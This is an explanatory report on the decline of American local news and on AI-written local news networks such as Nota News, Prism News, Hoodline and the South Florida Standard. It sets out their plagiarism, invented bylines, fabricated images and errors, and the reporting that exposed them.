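# AI-generated local news and the health of community civic information

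## Local reporting, its decline and how software writes news

Local news covers the council, schools, courts, police, businesses and people of one town, county or district. In the United States, newspapers have traditionally done most of this reporting, but almost 40% of them have disappeared since 2005. In the last few years, publishers have begun to fill part of the gap with articles written by software. Some of these publishers are old newspapers with far fewer staff than they once had, and others have no reporters.

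Much local news is civic information, meaning what residents need to know to take part in local public life, such as what the council decided, how it spends its budget and who is running for the school board. Very few residents have the time to collect this information themselves, even though most council meetings are open and most public records are available to anyone who asks.

### What a local reporter does

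Suppose a town council votes to spend $1.4 million on new water meters. The item is on page 140 of the agenda packet, in a list that the council passes in a single vote without discussion. A reporter who covers the council reads the packet beforehand, attends the meeting and notices the item. The next morning the reporter asks the clerk for the losing bids and, when the clerk hesitates, files a request under the state's public records law. A retired utility worker whom the reporter has known for years mentions that the winning firm belongs to the mayor's brother-in-law. The reporter checks this against the company register, calls the mayor, the firm and the other bidders, and publishes the story with their answers. If a figure is wrong, someone in town calls to complain and the paper prints a correction.

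None of this is especially difficult, but it is nobody else's job in town. The clerk records what the council decided but has no duty to find out why, and the press officer works for the council. Residents attend for the one item that affects their street. Some do excellent research, but they are unpaid and stop when the dispute is over.

Original reporting means gathering facts that are not yet public or that nobody has yet assembled. Reporters do this by interviewing people, attending events, requesting records and observing. It is also watchdog reporting when the purpose is to check what officials and companies do, as in the water-meter story.

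This is hard to sell. If the story shames the council into rebidding the contract and that saves $280,000, the saving in a town of 8,000 households is $35 each, whether or not they subscribe to the paper. The paper may gain a handful of subscribers. If officials behave well because they expect a reporter in the room, there is no story to sell. Economists call a benefit that goes to people outside a transaction a positive externality, and markets tend to supply too little of whatever produces one. Copyright also protects only the wording of a news story, not the facts in it, so a rival can retell the water-meter story the same afternoon.

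For most of the twentieth century, advertising hid how few readers would have paid for council coverage by itself. Car dealers and employers paid to reach the paper's readers, and publishers spent some of that money on covering the council.

### The size of the loss

The standard count of American local news outlets comes from Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism. *The State of Local News 2025* (Metzger, 2025) found that close to 3,500 newspapers had vanished since 2005 and that about 5,400 remained. It found no local news source in 212 counties. (The web introduction to the same research, also titled *The State of Local News 2025* (Medill Local News Initiative, 2025), gives 213, but the following year's figures are consistent with 212.) Another 1,525 counties had a single source, usually a weekly paper. Some 50 million people, about one American in seven, lived in these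 two groups of counties.

A news desert is researchers' term for a place with no local news source or very limited access to one. The Medill Local News Initiative uses a stricter definition in its count. In its podcast *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), Metzger describes news desert counties as those without any professional, locally based news.

According to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026. The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26 to 238, the largest annual increase in at least five years of records. Illinois lost 30 papers, and a 130-mile stretch across five counties in the south of the state now has essentially no local journalism.

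In the last year, 75 new outlets opened, mostly outside news deserts. Metzger found in 2025 that more than 90% of digital-only local sites are in metropolitan counties, while almost 80% of news deserts are in predominantly rural ones. Median household income in the deserts was $61,595, compared with $77,719 nationally, which makes them unattractive places to start an outlet that needs subscribers and advertisers. Nearly 70% of the papers lost were in mainly urban counties, but those counties had more papers to begin with, and their residents more often still have a local outlet to read.

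Counting outlets probably understates the decline, because a paper can survive with almost no staff. The *Southern Illinoisan* has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) measures reporters instead of outlets, and puts the national average at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. The group campaigns for support for local journalism, and its current figure is in "Local Journalist Equivalents", a constructed unit, so the comparison with 2002 is rough. Government employment data also show a decline, with the newspaper industry losing more than three-quarters of its jobs since 2005, including those of printers and drivers.

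The mix of stories also changes. In counties with fewer than five of these journalist equivalents per 100,000 residents, nearly one local article in five is about crime and justice, a share roughly 50% higher than in better-staffed counties. Crime takes less time to cover than a school budget because the police supply most of the facts.

### Why papers close

Local newspapers have declined mainly because advertising moved to the internet. Newspaper chains then bought weakened papers and merged many of them, particularly in the suburbs. More recently, the papers that closed have mostly been small independents, often ones whose owners wanted to retire and could not find a buyer.

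Rising costs have made the decline of local papers worse. The Medill Local News Initiative reports that newsprint prices rose nearly 18% over the past year and only one American producer was left by April, while analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall about 5% in 2026. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. Some weeklies also rely on the legal notices that local governments pay to publish, which can make a paper financially dependent on the government it covers. The *Aurelia Star* in Iowa closed in February 2025 after the county board voted against placing its notices there.

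Online readership, which was expected to replace print readership, is now shrinking too. Metzger found that monthly page views at 100 of the largest newspapers fell by more than 45% on average over the four years to 2025, and only 11 of the papers grew. A year later, Medill put the drop in traffic to local newspapers' sites at 50%, as reported in Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). One likely reason is that search engines now answer many questions with an AI-written summary at the top of the page, so fewer people click through to the articles. These summaries cannot explain the whole drop, because Google only began showing them to American users in general in May 2024, more than halfway through the period Metzger measured. Neither figure separates search traffic from other traffic.

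Public broadcasting might have made up for some of the lost local reporting. Public radio signals, including those from repeater transmitters, reach 82% of news deserts, and in nine counties a public station was the only local news source. But in July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already allocated to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to local stations. Roughly two-thirds of stations had received over 10% of their funding this way, and about one in ten had received over 40%. The most dependent stations tended to be in poor, rural areas, where local donors are least able to replace the lost money.

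### From templates to language models

Software was writing news well before the current wave of AI. In template automation, a programmer writes sentences with gaps, and software fills them from a database. A basketball template might read "HOME TEAM beat VISITING TEAM by POINTS on DAY", with a rule that replaces "beat" with "routed" when the margin exceeds twenty points. The Associated Press began producing company earnings reports this way in 2014, and the *Los Angeles Times* used Quakebot to write about earthquakes.

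A template system can only print sentences that somebody wrote in advance, so its mistakes come from bad data or faulty rules. In June 2017 Quakebot published a report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara. The earthquake had happened in 1925, but the US Geological Survey had accidentally sent an alert while correcting its records. In August 2023 the newspaper chain Gannett paused an automated high-school sports service after the *Columbus Dispatch* ran a match report with raw placeholders where the team mascots should have been. Readers can usually spot errors like these. The greater limitation is that templates need tidy data, so they work for scores, weather and house sales but not for a three-hour argument about zoning.

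A large language model has no such restriction. It is trained on a great deal of text and writes by predicting likely next words. A publisher can give it meeting minutes, a transcript or a police log and get back fluent prose in seconds. But because nobody wrote the sentences beforehand, nothing confines them to the facts supplied. A statement the model produces without support in its source material is a fabricated claim, often called a hallucination. Such a claim is harder to spot than a missing mascot because it reads just like the accurate sentences around it.

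### How a machine-written article is made

An article is machine-written if a large language model produced all or most of its text, whether or not a person reviewed it. First, a person chooses the input for each story, or a script selects it automatically. This choice determines most of what the article can contain.

Official documents such as agendas, minutes, budgets, police logs and press releases are the easiest input to get. They tend to record decisions reliably but omit anything awkward, because the institution's own employees write them. An article that a model writes from council minutes will include the vote and the price of the water meters, but if the supplier is a council member's brother-in-law, it won't mention that. Police logs pose a different risk because prosecutors may later drop the charges, and a site that never returns to the case will leave the arrest online.

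Recordings of meetings contain more, including the arguments and the objections from the floor. But speech-recognition software must first turn the sound into text, and it can misspell surnames, attribute one member's remarks to another, or render "fifteen" as "fifty". The model writes its article from this transcript, so the errors can carry over.

Another outlet's story gives a model the most to work with, because somebody has already done the reporting. A model working from the local paper's article can include the brother-in-law, the losing bids and the mayor's response. It will also repeat any error in the original, and it will miss any later correction unless someone checks for one. Plain copying is another risk. The AI company Nota closed its local news sites in spring 2026 after journalists at Axios and Poynter, a journalism institute, found dozens of lifted quotations, phrases and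 photographs on them.

The next step is the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model along with the input. A bad prompt can create errors by itself. If the publisher asks for 400 words and a quotation, and the input is a two-line entry in the minutes, the model has to add material that isn't in the input. When the input is a long agenda packet, a script may cut it to a manageable length and leave out, for example, page 140.

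The model then produces a draft, which can contain outright fabrications as well as misreadings that are harder to catch. Suppose the minutes for a vote on a contract contain the line "motion to table carried, 4–3". In American procedure, this means the council put the matter off. A draft saying the council "rejected" the contract 4–3 would be false, even though the vote count is right. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but they still can't recover from the minutes a fact that the clerk left out.

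After that, a person may or may not check the draft. An editor who compares every name, number and quotation with the source material should catch most fabricated claims, but one who only reads for sense will miss many, because the draft is coherent even where it is wrong. Careful checking is slow, and since drafting costs almost nothing, checking quickly becomes the main expense and the obvious thing to cut. Even a careful editor can't tell from the source material alone whether it is right, and would have to phone someone to find out.

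At publication the software adds a headline, a picture, a date and a byline, any of which can be wrong. For example, dozens of states have a Springfield, so the picture can show the wrong one. The byline also determines whether anyone is accountable for the article, because a reader who spots a mistake needs a real person to write to. The article then goes out through search engines, social media, newsletters and news apps, where other sites may use it as input for their own articles. If the first publisher later corrects the story, the copies don't change.

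### Original reporting and rewriting

Rewriting means producing a new text from facts that another outlet or a press release has already published. Newspapers did it by hand long before they had software to help, and it can be useful, as when it gives readers a clear summary of a school-closure notice. But it adds no facts to those already public, and it depends on someone else to keep supplying them.

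Medill's researchers needed a working test of this distinction to decide which outlets to count. According to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Methodology*, they looked through several editions of each newspaper, where possible, for coverage of meetings such as those of the school board or county commission. They left out news aggregators and AI-generated content farms. For Patch, a national network of community websites too big to review by hand, they wrote a program that collected the ten most recent stories from each site. A site passed if at least two of the ten were originally reported and less than a month old.

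This standard is not demanding, but only 535 of Patch's more than 11,000 sites met it. Nearly all the rest carried only a newsletter of briefs aggregated from elsewhere. Counting websites alone would have suggested that Patch had grown more than fivefold in a year.

Both reporters and software can produce original reporting or rewrite existing material. A reporter who retypes a press release is rewriting. A program that searches ten years of building permits and finds that one inspector approved every house that later flooded is doing original reporting, because nobody had put those facts together before, although someone still has to ask the inspector about it. Summaries of meeting recordings are the hardest to classify. If no journalist attended, the summary may be the only account that most residents ever see, and it draws on no other outlet's work. But a recording contains only what people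 chose to say in public, and the software that summarizes it does not ask follow-up questions after the meeting, such as who owns a company that was discussed.

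## Nota News and Prism News, two networks meant for counties without newspapers

Two companies tried to use software to cover American counties that had lost their newspapers. Nota News ran 11 local sites from September 2025 to March 2026. Prism News announced more than 200 publications in May 2026, including sites for dozens of counties, and took all of them offline in August. Both relied heavily on stories that local reporters had already written, and several of the places they covered still had plenty of reporters.

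### Hoodline's invented reporters

Hoodline had tried something similar before them. It began in 2014 as a San Francisco neighborhood news site with a human staff, and Impress3 bought it in 2020. In *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles* (2024), the CNN reporter Gold described Hoodline as a chain of city sites where it was hard to find an article that software had not written. Much of the text appeared to come from press releases, social media posts and other outlets' stories.

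Hoodline's articles carried bylines such as Sarah Kim and Jake Rodriguez. In 2023 some of these names came with biographies and realistic headshots. One biography described "Nina", an invented reporter, or AI persona, as a Bay Area native who wrote about food and technology. Hoodline later deleted the faces and biographies, put a small "AI" badge beside each name, and asked the Internet Archive to remove its copies of the old pages. Zachary Chen, Impress3's chief executive, said the names would eventually belong to AI news anchors in short videos, and that an anchor could hardly be called "Hoodline San Francisco".

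Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, which teaches people how to judge news sources, called the badge "an empty gesture toward transparency". His criticism seems fair, because a publisher who wants readers to know that software wrote an article can say so in the byline. Putting a human name there, next to a tiny badge, mostly undermines the disclosure.

The Dallas Observer found that a network covering more than 25 large cities had credited a single persona with stories about several different places within five hours. After the Miami New Times broke the news of an investigation into a deadly police raid, Hoodline published a version of the story credited to a persona named Ethan, according to the paper's *Robo-Reporting*.

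Chen defended the network as a service to news deserts, a term that doesn't fit Chicago or Los Angeles well. But Hoodline in 2024 did have advantages its successors lacked. Chen said it was profitable and employed dozens of full-time editors who oversaw every article. He also said traffic had grown twentyfold since the purchase, though he didn't say how much traffic it had.

### How Nota News made its stories

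Nota mainly sells AI tools to newsrooms. Its software suggests headlines, summarizes articles and turns transcripts into drafts, and its customers have included the *Boston Globe* and the newspaper chain Lee Enterprises. In September 2025 the company used the same tools to launch its own news sites. In its launch announcement, which Poynter (2026) later compared with what the sites published, Nota promised daily coverage of government, schools and sports in English and Spanish, and named Microsoft as a partner. Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, wrote on LinkedIn that the sites were "nearly automated", that starting a new one would soon take under ten minutes, and that one bilingual editor could look after ten or more communities.

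Nota's stated process started from public documents. Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield*, the first report on the Virginia sites, describes an internal dashboard that collected public records, permits, press releases and news-wire items, turned them into story suggestions, and ranked the suggestions by predicted engagement. Such a ranking would tend to put a fight at a high school above a contract for water meters. Brandau said Nota's policy required primary sources, such as government documents, and that staff wrote and fact-checked every story.

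In practice, two part-time editors ran all 11 sites. Isabella Rolz, the editorial director, handled six, and Jorge Rodríguez, a science and environment reporter living in Guatemala, handled five. Rodríguez told Poynter that he often Googled the county and used whatever came up, including articles from local news outlets. He ran this material through Nota's tools, looked over the result and published it under his own name. The Spanish version came from Google Translate. His target was 10 to 15 stories a day, and no editor checked them.

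Poynter found more than 70 stories, going back to October, that took reporting, writing or photographs from local journalists without credit. At least 53 journalists at 29 outlets had done the original work. Most of the copies kept the original's structure and changed the wording a little. Rolz, who declined to comment, had her byline on 41 of the stories.

The editors also missed errors that a local reader would have spotted. On March 3, 2026, the site for Davis and Weber counties in Utah reported that the state legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. KSL, a Salt Lake City broadcaster, had published that story on February 29, 2024. By 2026 the bill was law, the lawmaker in the story had left the legislature, and the story had no particular connection to Weber County. An editor who didn't know Utah politics could still have caught the error by checking the date on KSL's page.

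In another case, the *Kansas City Star* explained in a story about a high school fight why it was not naming the students. Nota's version kept the explanation, including the words "The Star", but did not mention the newspaper again.

Some mistakes probably came from the software. An article about a library's events turned the painter Georgia O'Keeffe into "Ga. O'Keeffe", as though her first name were the state, and a police dog became a "K-nine". These errors are easy to fix, but the altered quotations are more serious. Poynter found paraphrases inside quotation marks in several stories, so real people were quoted using words they never said.

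### The closure and the argument over blame

Nota News closed within days of the first outside questions. Tom Lappas, who publishes the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia, had found his paper's stories and photographs on Nota's Henrico site. Axios asked Nota about them on Friday, March 27. The company pulled some stories that day, dismissed Rodríguez on Monday and had taken down all 11 sites by Tuesday, according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*. Brandau first told Poynter the takedown was a pause, but half an hour later in the same interview he decided the sites would not return.

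Some of the copied outlets were Nota's customers. Poynter matched three of the stories to television stations owned by Nexstar, whose deal with Nota was worth $600,000, according to Nota's website. Another three stories closely resembled articles in the *Star*, whose owner, McClatchy, also used Nota's tools. Neither Nexstar nor McClatchy commented. In a memo published in Kennedy's *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota*, the *Globe* assured its newsroom that it had no part in the experiment and told everyone to stop using Nota. The Institute for Nonprofit News, which offers its 500 member newsrooms discounts on Nota's products, said that it did not use the article generator itself. Community Journals, a small South Carolina publisher, learned from Poynter that Nota News had copied two of its articles. It paid Nota $99 a month but had already decided to cancel because the tool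 was not saving it much work.

Brandau blamed a "failure of contractor journalists to follow our editorial standards". Rodríguez apologized, but said there were no written rules and no manual, and that when he asked how to credit photographs, he was told not to worry about it yet. He said nobody had told him to avoid local news stories, and that he could not have met the quota through ordinary reporting. He also said he had not thought of the work as journalism, because Nota had told him the sites were a demonstration for clients.

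A third journalist, Dulce Ramos, worked on the sites until December and used only official websites and public images. For stories about county board meetings, she listened to the recordings on YouTube. So it was possible to use Nota's tools without copying anyone, and Rodríguez could have done the same. But Ramos produced 10 to 15 stories a week, while Rodríguez's target amounted to 50 to 75 over a five-day week. Even if Nota had a rule about primary sources, its target made the rule very hard to follow.

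Brandau's explanation also leaves out how much easier the software made copying. Rewriting other people's articles by hand is tedious, and a person on a quota might not bother. With a tool that rewords any text in seconds, copying became the quickest way to meet the target. Nota could also have run each draft through a plagiarism checker, which schools have used for decades.

Brandau also defended the sites as experiments that were never meant for the public, which is hard to believe. The launch announcement listed all 11 web addresses, and Brandau had asked people on LinkedIn to share the news. The site for Sutter County, California, included a request to readers for $5 a month. Brandau said this was also a test and had brought in no money.

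### Prism News and its 40 personas

Prism, a startup in Tel Aviv with four employees, went further and removed the editor from individual stories. In its launch announcement, Prism Media (2026) argued that a rural county, like a scattered community of bonsai growers, is too small to support a publication written by people, but that software might make publications cheap enough for several hundred of them together to turn a profit. Its list of publications therefore mixed county news sites with magazines for sourdough bakers, drone racers and employees of the accounting firm KPMG, whose American firm was unaware of Prism. The venture capital fund Flex Capital, whose early investments usually run from $500,000 to $2 million, funded the company.

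Interlochen Public Radio, a station in northern Michigan, published the first investigation, *Michigan's newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others' reporting* (2026). It examined Prism's site for Grand Traverse County, which published two to six local stories a day under nearly 40 names, all of them AI personas. Prism acknowledged on its disclosure page that nobody edited individual articles by hand before they ran, although people supervised the publication as a whole. It also warned that the system might misspell names, put dates in the wrong order or miss context.

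The station found similar errors and some that were worse. One article put Traverse City in southwest Michigan, when it is in the northwest. Another gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county prosecutor, and voters might act on that information.

Daniel Koren, Prism's head of growth partnerships, denied that the company copied articles. In Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026), a newsletter investigation, Koren explained that Prism used licensed AI search tools to collect facts from "multiple independent sources". The system then wrote a new article from scratch, often with a different structure and angle. ("Pink slime" is a disparaging name for sites that imitate local newspapers while hiding who is behind them. Prism fits it loosely, since it advertised its use of AI.)

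Koren's account does not fit the stories that reporters traced, though it may be accurate for others. Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer, read an article about himself on Prism and said nobody from the company had contacted him. The article summarized a piece by UpNorthLive, a local television station's site, and used its photographs. Allan Leibowitz, who runs digitalDrummer, an Australian site about electronic drums, found that Prism had published matching articles for eight of ten stories he ran between June 10 and July 15. One reported his own measurements of the delay between hitting a drum pad and hearing the sound. Manufacturers rarely publish these figures, so Prism is unlikely to have had another independent source. Its article took its numbers from an old version of his table and ranked the products wrongly. Koren then emailed Leibowitz a link to the article and suggested he share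 it with his readers.

David Hoppe, a media and technology lawyer, thought Koren's explanation might be more damaging than admitting to copying, even though copyright does not cover facts. In Spin Class' *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026), he compared it to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which the defendant had built a product from a competitor's material and unsuccessfully claimed fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Hoppe saw less risk for Prism's investors, unless one of them sat on the board and kept funding the company after learning what it did.

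#### Pictures of real people

Prism also illustrated its stories with AI-generated images, many of which depicted real people and events. One showed Ezell on a hill at sunset, watching over chickens on a farm that was not his. In other cases the software changed a person's race. A story about local flooding included an image of sheriff's deputies rescuing people in a life raft, but no such rescue happened.

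Prism labeled the pictures as AI illustrations and sometimes ran them next to real photographs from other outlets. The label does not help much when the subject is a named person. A reader who knows software drew the picture will still assume it looks roughly like the farmer or official, because otherwise there would be no reason to include it. Ezell himself was mildly worried that the size of the chicken coop might make people think his business was much bigger than it is.

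#### The name of a minor

In the most serious error, Prism's version of an Interlochen Public Radio story included a teenager's real name, which the station had withheld. The station had interviewed the teenager's parent. Another resident had attacked the teenager at a residential facility with a long history of abuse allegations.

Prism removed the name after the station complained, but published no correction and would not explain how the name had got there. Maxwell Howard, the reporter who investigated Prism for the station, guessed that the software had found it in other public material, such as government records. If so, the fault came from combining facts from many sources, which Koren had presented as a strength. Doing so can restore a detail that a reporter deliberately left out. The original article gives little sign that a name was withheld, because it would read the same if the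 reporter had never known it. Hoppe thought the family might have grounds to sue for invasion of privacy and negligence.

Koren defended Prism by saying that every business makes mistakes and that Prism corrected its own when it learned of them. Koren added that software has an advantage because each fix permanently improves the system. Koren is partly right, since a newspaper has to teach every new reporter not to name a child who has been abused, while Prism could add one check and apply it to 200 sites that afternoon. But a later fix can't help a teenager whose name is already online, and someone has to notice the mistake before Prism can fix it. Koren would not say how Prism found its errors. In the Michigan cases, Interlochen Public Radio found them, without being paid for the work.

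#### Personas and accountability

Prism's personas had the same "AI" badges as Hoodline's, each linking to an explanation. One persona, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", was presented as having a PhD. An article under that name about a measles outbreak among Arizona farmworkers listed symptoms and described how the disease might have spread, but it had no quotations or links to sources. Spin Class found no badges on Prism's social media accounts, where many people first see local news.

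Rodríguez at Nota was at least a real person who could tell reporters what he had done once they found him, but the measles article had no such person behind it.

Prism's sites went down on August 13, 2026, as Spin Class was finishing its second article. According to Howard (2026), in *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news*, a message in their place said that Prism had "completed our initial experiment" and was suspending all activity for the foreseeable future. The company gave no other reason. It had also cleared months of posts from its Facebook pages.

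### What ten dollars pays for

In March 2026 Brandau told the *Wall Street Journal* that a Nota News story cost less than $10. Lappas, the Henrico publisher, told Poynter that a properly reported and fact-checked article can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, including the reporter's and editor's time and expenses such as public records fees. A $500 article, toward the low end of that range, would cost at least 50 times as much as a Nota News story.

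Rodríguez was earning $30 an hour by the time he left, so $10 bought 20 minutes of his work even if everything else was free. That is enough time to find an article, run it through the software, skim the draft and translate it, but not to check anything. As Lappas pointed out, somebody would have to watch the recording of a three-hour meeting to know whether the software had summarized it correctly. At Rodríguez's rate, that would cost $90.

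Ramos's way of working falls somewhere in between. If she worked 20 hours a week at the same hourly rate, which is only a guess, her stories would have cost $40 to $60 each. That is still very cheap, and it might be good value for a county with no other coverage. It pays for a careful reading of the official record, but not for finding out what the record leaves out.

One of the copied stories illustrates the reporting that the larger sum pays for. In January 2026 Dina Weinstein, a reporter at the *Henrico Citizen*, saw videos of a local Mexican bakery's holiday cakes and hundreds of enthusiastic responses to them. She visited the bakery, interviewed the staff in Spanish, tasted the cake, took photographs and looked up the size of the county's Hispanic population. Nota News copied nearly all of her article, which quoted three people.

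Brandau argued for cheap automation on the grounds that software could handle routine stories while reporters did more ambitious work. A bakery feature is about as routine as local news gets, but hardly anything in this one was available to software until Weinstein went there. The cakes, for example, weren't mentioned in any agenda or press release.

The $10 also excludes what other publishers spent on the original reporting. If the 70 copied stories cost $500 each to report, the outlets paid $35,000 for work that Nota's editors redid for less than $700. Prism gave no cost per story, but it had four employees and did no editing by hand, so its cost was presumably even lower.

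### Who read the sites

Very few people seem to have read Nota News. Brandau said the copied stories had received "maybe three, six, nine views" each, probably from the company's own engineers. He was answering questions about plagiarism, so he had a reason to give a low figure, but officials in Henrico and Chesterfield counties also told Axios they had not known the sites existed. If a story cost close to $10 and had nine views, each view cost about a dollar, compared with 25 cents per reader for a $500 story with 2,000 readers.

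Chris Mammen, an intellectual property lawyer, told Poynter that copyright protection is the same whether nobody sees a copy or a million people do, so the small audience is no defense. How much text a publisher may lawfully reuse depends on the circumstances. The law on copying photographs is clearer, and Poynter found more than 30 copied images.

Prism claimed hundreds of thousands of visitors in its launch announcement. A couple of months later, Koren told Spin Class that the vast majority of the sites had very little traffic, and that many had almost no readers because Google had not yet indexed them. Both claims can be true if a few sites had most of the visitors.

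These two networks probably did little harm to other publishers, because the networks failed. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy program at Poynter, raised a common objection, that sites like Prism's crowd out legitimate local news by taking its clicks and advertising. They could in principle, but a story with nine views takes almost none of either.

The objection is stronger as a warning about what would happen if the sites succeeded. Suppose a site rewrites everything published by a paper with three reporters. If the site attracts enough readers and advertisers, the paper has to lay off one reporter. The paper then publishes less, and so does the site, because it has less to rewrite. Even an owner who foresees this may not leave the paper enough business to survive. An owner with 200 sites loses little when one of them has fewer stories to run, and another company might rewrite the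 paper's stories anyway.

An aggregator that names and links to the original story can send readers to it, which may benefit both. But Nota's versions usually removed references to the original outlet, and Prism credited other outlets only in some photo captions.

### Did the networks fill news deserts?

Both companies justified their networks by citing the lack of local news. Nota said it had used Medill's data to choose its first counties, and Brandau wrote that those counties "no longer have local outlets". Axios found that several of them were not on Medill's list of news deserts. Johnson County, Kansas, already had dedicated local outlets, and Henrico had the *Citizen*, whose publisher has covered the county for 28 years.

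Prism chose similar places. Grand Traverse County had at least a public radio station and a television newsroom, and Prism used both. In its launch announcement, Prism offered civic news to residents of Onondaga County, New York, which includes Syracuse. It also had sites for Baltimore and Albuquerque.

This was partly due to careless research, but the method also pushes a network toward places with reporters. Rodríguez found local articles in his search results because local outlets had written them. In a county with no outlets, the same search would have turned up little besides press releases.

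Gallup, New Mexico, is the closest thing to a test of what happens when local reporting becomes scarce. Its daily paper, the *Gallup Independent*, closed in February 2026 after more than a century. Prism had opened a site for surrounding McKinley County in October 2025. By July 2026 the site had about 7,400 Facebook followers, more than any other Prism site in the state.

That month, monsoon rains flooded the city. Prism published a story about a woman drowning in floods, and residents thought it was about the current ones (Lohmann, 2026, *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding, they say an AI news*). She had died the year before, and the July floods had killed nobody. Another Prism story described the robbery and beating of two women at the local Walmart. The date of the robbery, March 2020, appeared further down, but about 250 people shared the story and dozens commented, mostly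 worried about safety at the store. City officials discussed how to warn the public about Prism at a meeting they had called to deal with the floods and a broken water main.

Mahadevan noticed that Prism's articles elsewhere drew on other outlets' reporting, whereas those in McKinley County seemed to come largely from Facebook posts. He took this as a sign that the county was a real news desert. Metzger, who directs Medill's count of local outlets, disagreed. He pointed out in Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don't always get in the way* that the county still had a weekly newspaper and two public broadcasting stations. Both may be right, because a weekly and two small stations keep a county off Medill's list of news deserts but may not produce enough reporting to supply a site with new stories every day.

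Metzger thought stale stories were predictable, because a system with little recent material to draw on will pull in items from one or several years ago without detecting that they are old. On this view, the software is least reliable in the places that need it most. The Utah day care story shows that old news can also be published where reporting is plentiful, so scarcity is not the only cause. But Gallup had fewer accurate reports to correct the impression.

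Prism did publish some useful information there. In May it ran a story, based partly on federal data, about a data center proposed for an industrial site in Gallup. The story misdated the city council's decision to defer the project by one day, giving April 29 instead of April 28. The error was minor, and a resident who read only this article would still have learned that a data center might be coming. The weekly *Gallup Sun* had broken the story.

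Metzger also noted that several of the 84 counties Prism said it covered had recently lost a newspaper, so the company was right about where local news was needed, but it had no source of facts for those places. Official records and recordings are one such source, as Ramos showed. Daily News, a company launched in October 2026, bases its articles mainly on transcripts of public meetings. By early December it had 45 sites, 11 of them without a local editor, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*.

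## The South Florida Standard and other invented newsrooms

Nota and Prism put their company names on their sites, and Prism labeled its AI personas. The South Florida Standard did neither. It called itself an "independent, locally owned digital news publication", as Harrison Dupré notes in *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down*. It listed its editor-in-chief as Sofia Delgado, a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah, near Miami, but she and her colleagues were invented. The site published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday.

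The Florida Trib, a statewide news outlet, and Question Everything, a podcast about media and technology, exposed the site in May 2026. WLRN also ran their investigation, as *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026). The invented staff had AI-generated headshots and biographies full of South Florida clichés. A few had social media profiles, created in early 2026, with no posts or followers.

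The Standard's articles were about real events, such as the breakdown of state budget talks and deaths in state mental hospitals. Software had produced them by rewording other outlets' stories, many apparently from Florida Politics, a site that Peter Schorsch publishes. Schorsch said AI bots sometimes copy so much from his site at once that readers can't open it. A suspicious reader who looked up one of the Standard's stories would have found it confirmed elsewhere, so the usual advice to compare sources would not have exposed the Standard.

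### The trail to a reputation firm

The site listed no owner, so the Trib asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with two decades of experience in web development, to examine the site's code. Frechette found the same source code behind the Charleston Sentinel, a supposed local news site in South Carolina, and the San Francisco Download, which covered technology. He was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that tries to improve what people find when they search for its clients. Its founder, Drew Chapin, is a former startup chief executive who pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors.

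Shared code is fairly weak evidence by itself, because thousands of unrelated sites use the same templates. Links to one particular company are harder to dismiss. At least nine of the reporter personas on the three sites also had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. At times in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage had such a name, and one of the names was Drew Chapin. A persona who wrote about cars shared a name with someone convicted of selling nonexistent Ferraris.

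The likely purpose was to change search results. An employer who looks up a job applicant rarely reads past the first page. If a reporter with the applicant's name has a biography, a personal website and a dozen bylines, those pages can push news of a conviction further down. Chapin had taught a similar method in a webinar for a support group for people convicted of white-collar crimes. He told members to "really displace the old stuff" with websites, podcasts and interviews of their own. The Trib did not report that any of the nine people had paid for a fake namesake or knew about one, and Chapin would not confirm or deny who his clients were.

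The site's administrators first replied by email without giving their names. They said that AI had generated the reporters' names at random, that any match with a real person was a coincidence, and that they had not meant to plagiarize. Coincidence is possible for the Standard alone, where two names matched, but it is very hard to believe for a homepage where every name matched, including the operator's.

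Chapin later acknowledged that the Standard was his. He described it as a six-month experiment, partly meant to show why his clients' unwanted search results persisted, although archived pages of the San Francisco Download go back to 2023. He said he had set up 17 such sites, including a Hawaiian medical journal, but would not give a full list.

Chapin also defended his regular work, which he said helps people with nonviolent convictions find jobs and housing. The aim is reasonable, since someone who has served a sentence may not deserve to have the conviction come up first in every search forever. But the method would work just as well for someone still cheating investors, and it fills a town's search results with fake journalists.

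The Standard's administrators removed the staff biographies after the Trib started asking about them, then took down the whole site. By September, its web address led to the Trib's investigation (Payne, 2026, *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*).

### How an invented newsroom makes money

Copying other people's news for profit is older than language models. Boing Boing (2020) reported on a BuzzFeed News investigation into roughly 100 sites, some dating from 2015, that plagiarized major outlets while posing as local and financial news. The sites earned money from advertising, email subscriptions and referrals to dubious investments.

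Software has mainly made this cheaper. A reporter at 404 Media once paid a freelancer $365.63 to build a site that automatically rewrote other outlets' technology stories. Chapin needed only a $10 domain name and a short prompt. In 15 minutes, while a reporter watched, an AI assistant built him a site with a mission statement, a masthead, invented staff and a set of articles.

The next step is to publish many articles. Each one can turn up in a different search, and local subjects have little competition. Perhaps three pages will mention a zoning dispute in a small town, compared with the thousands that may mention a presidential speech. Search rankings also depend on the site as a whole, including what it usually covers and who links to it. Chapin wanted to build what he called "geographic topical authority", meaning that a site with hundreds of articles about South Florida should rank better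 in the next search about the region.

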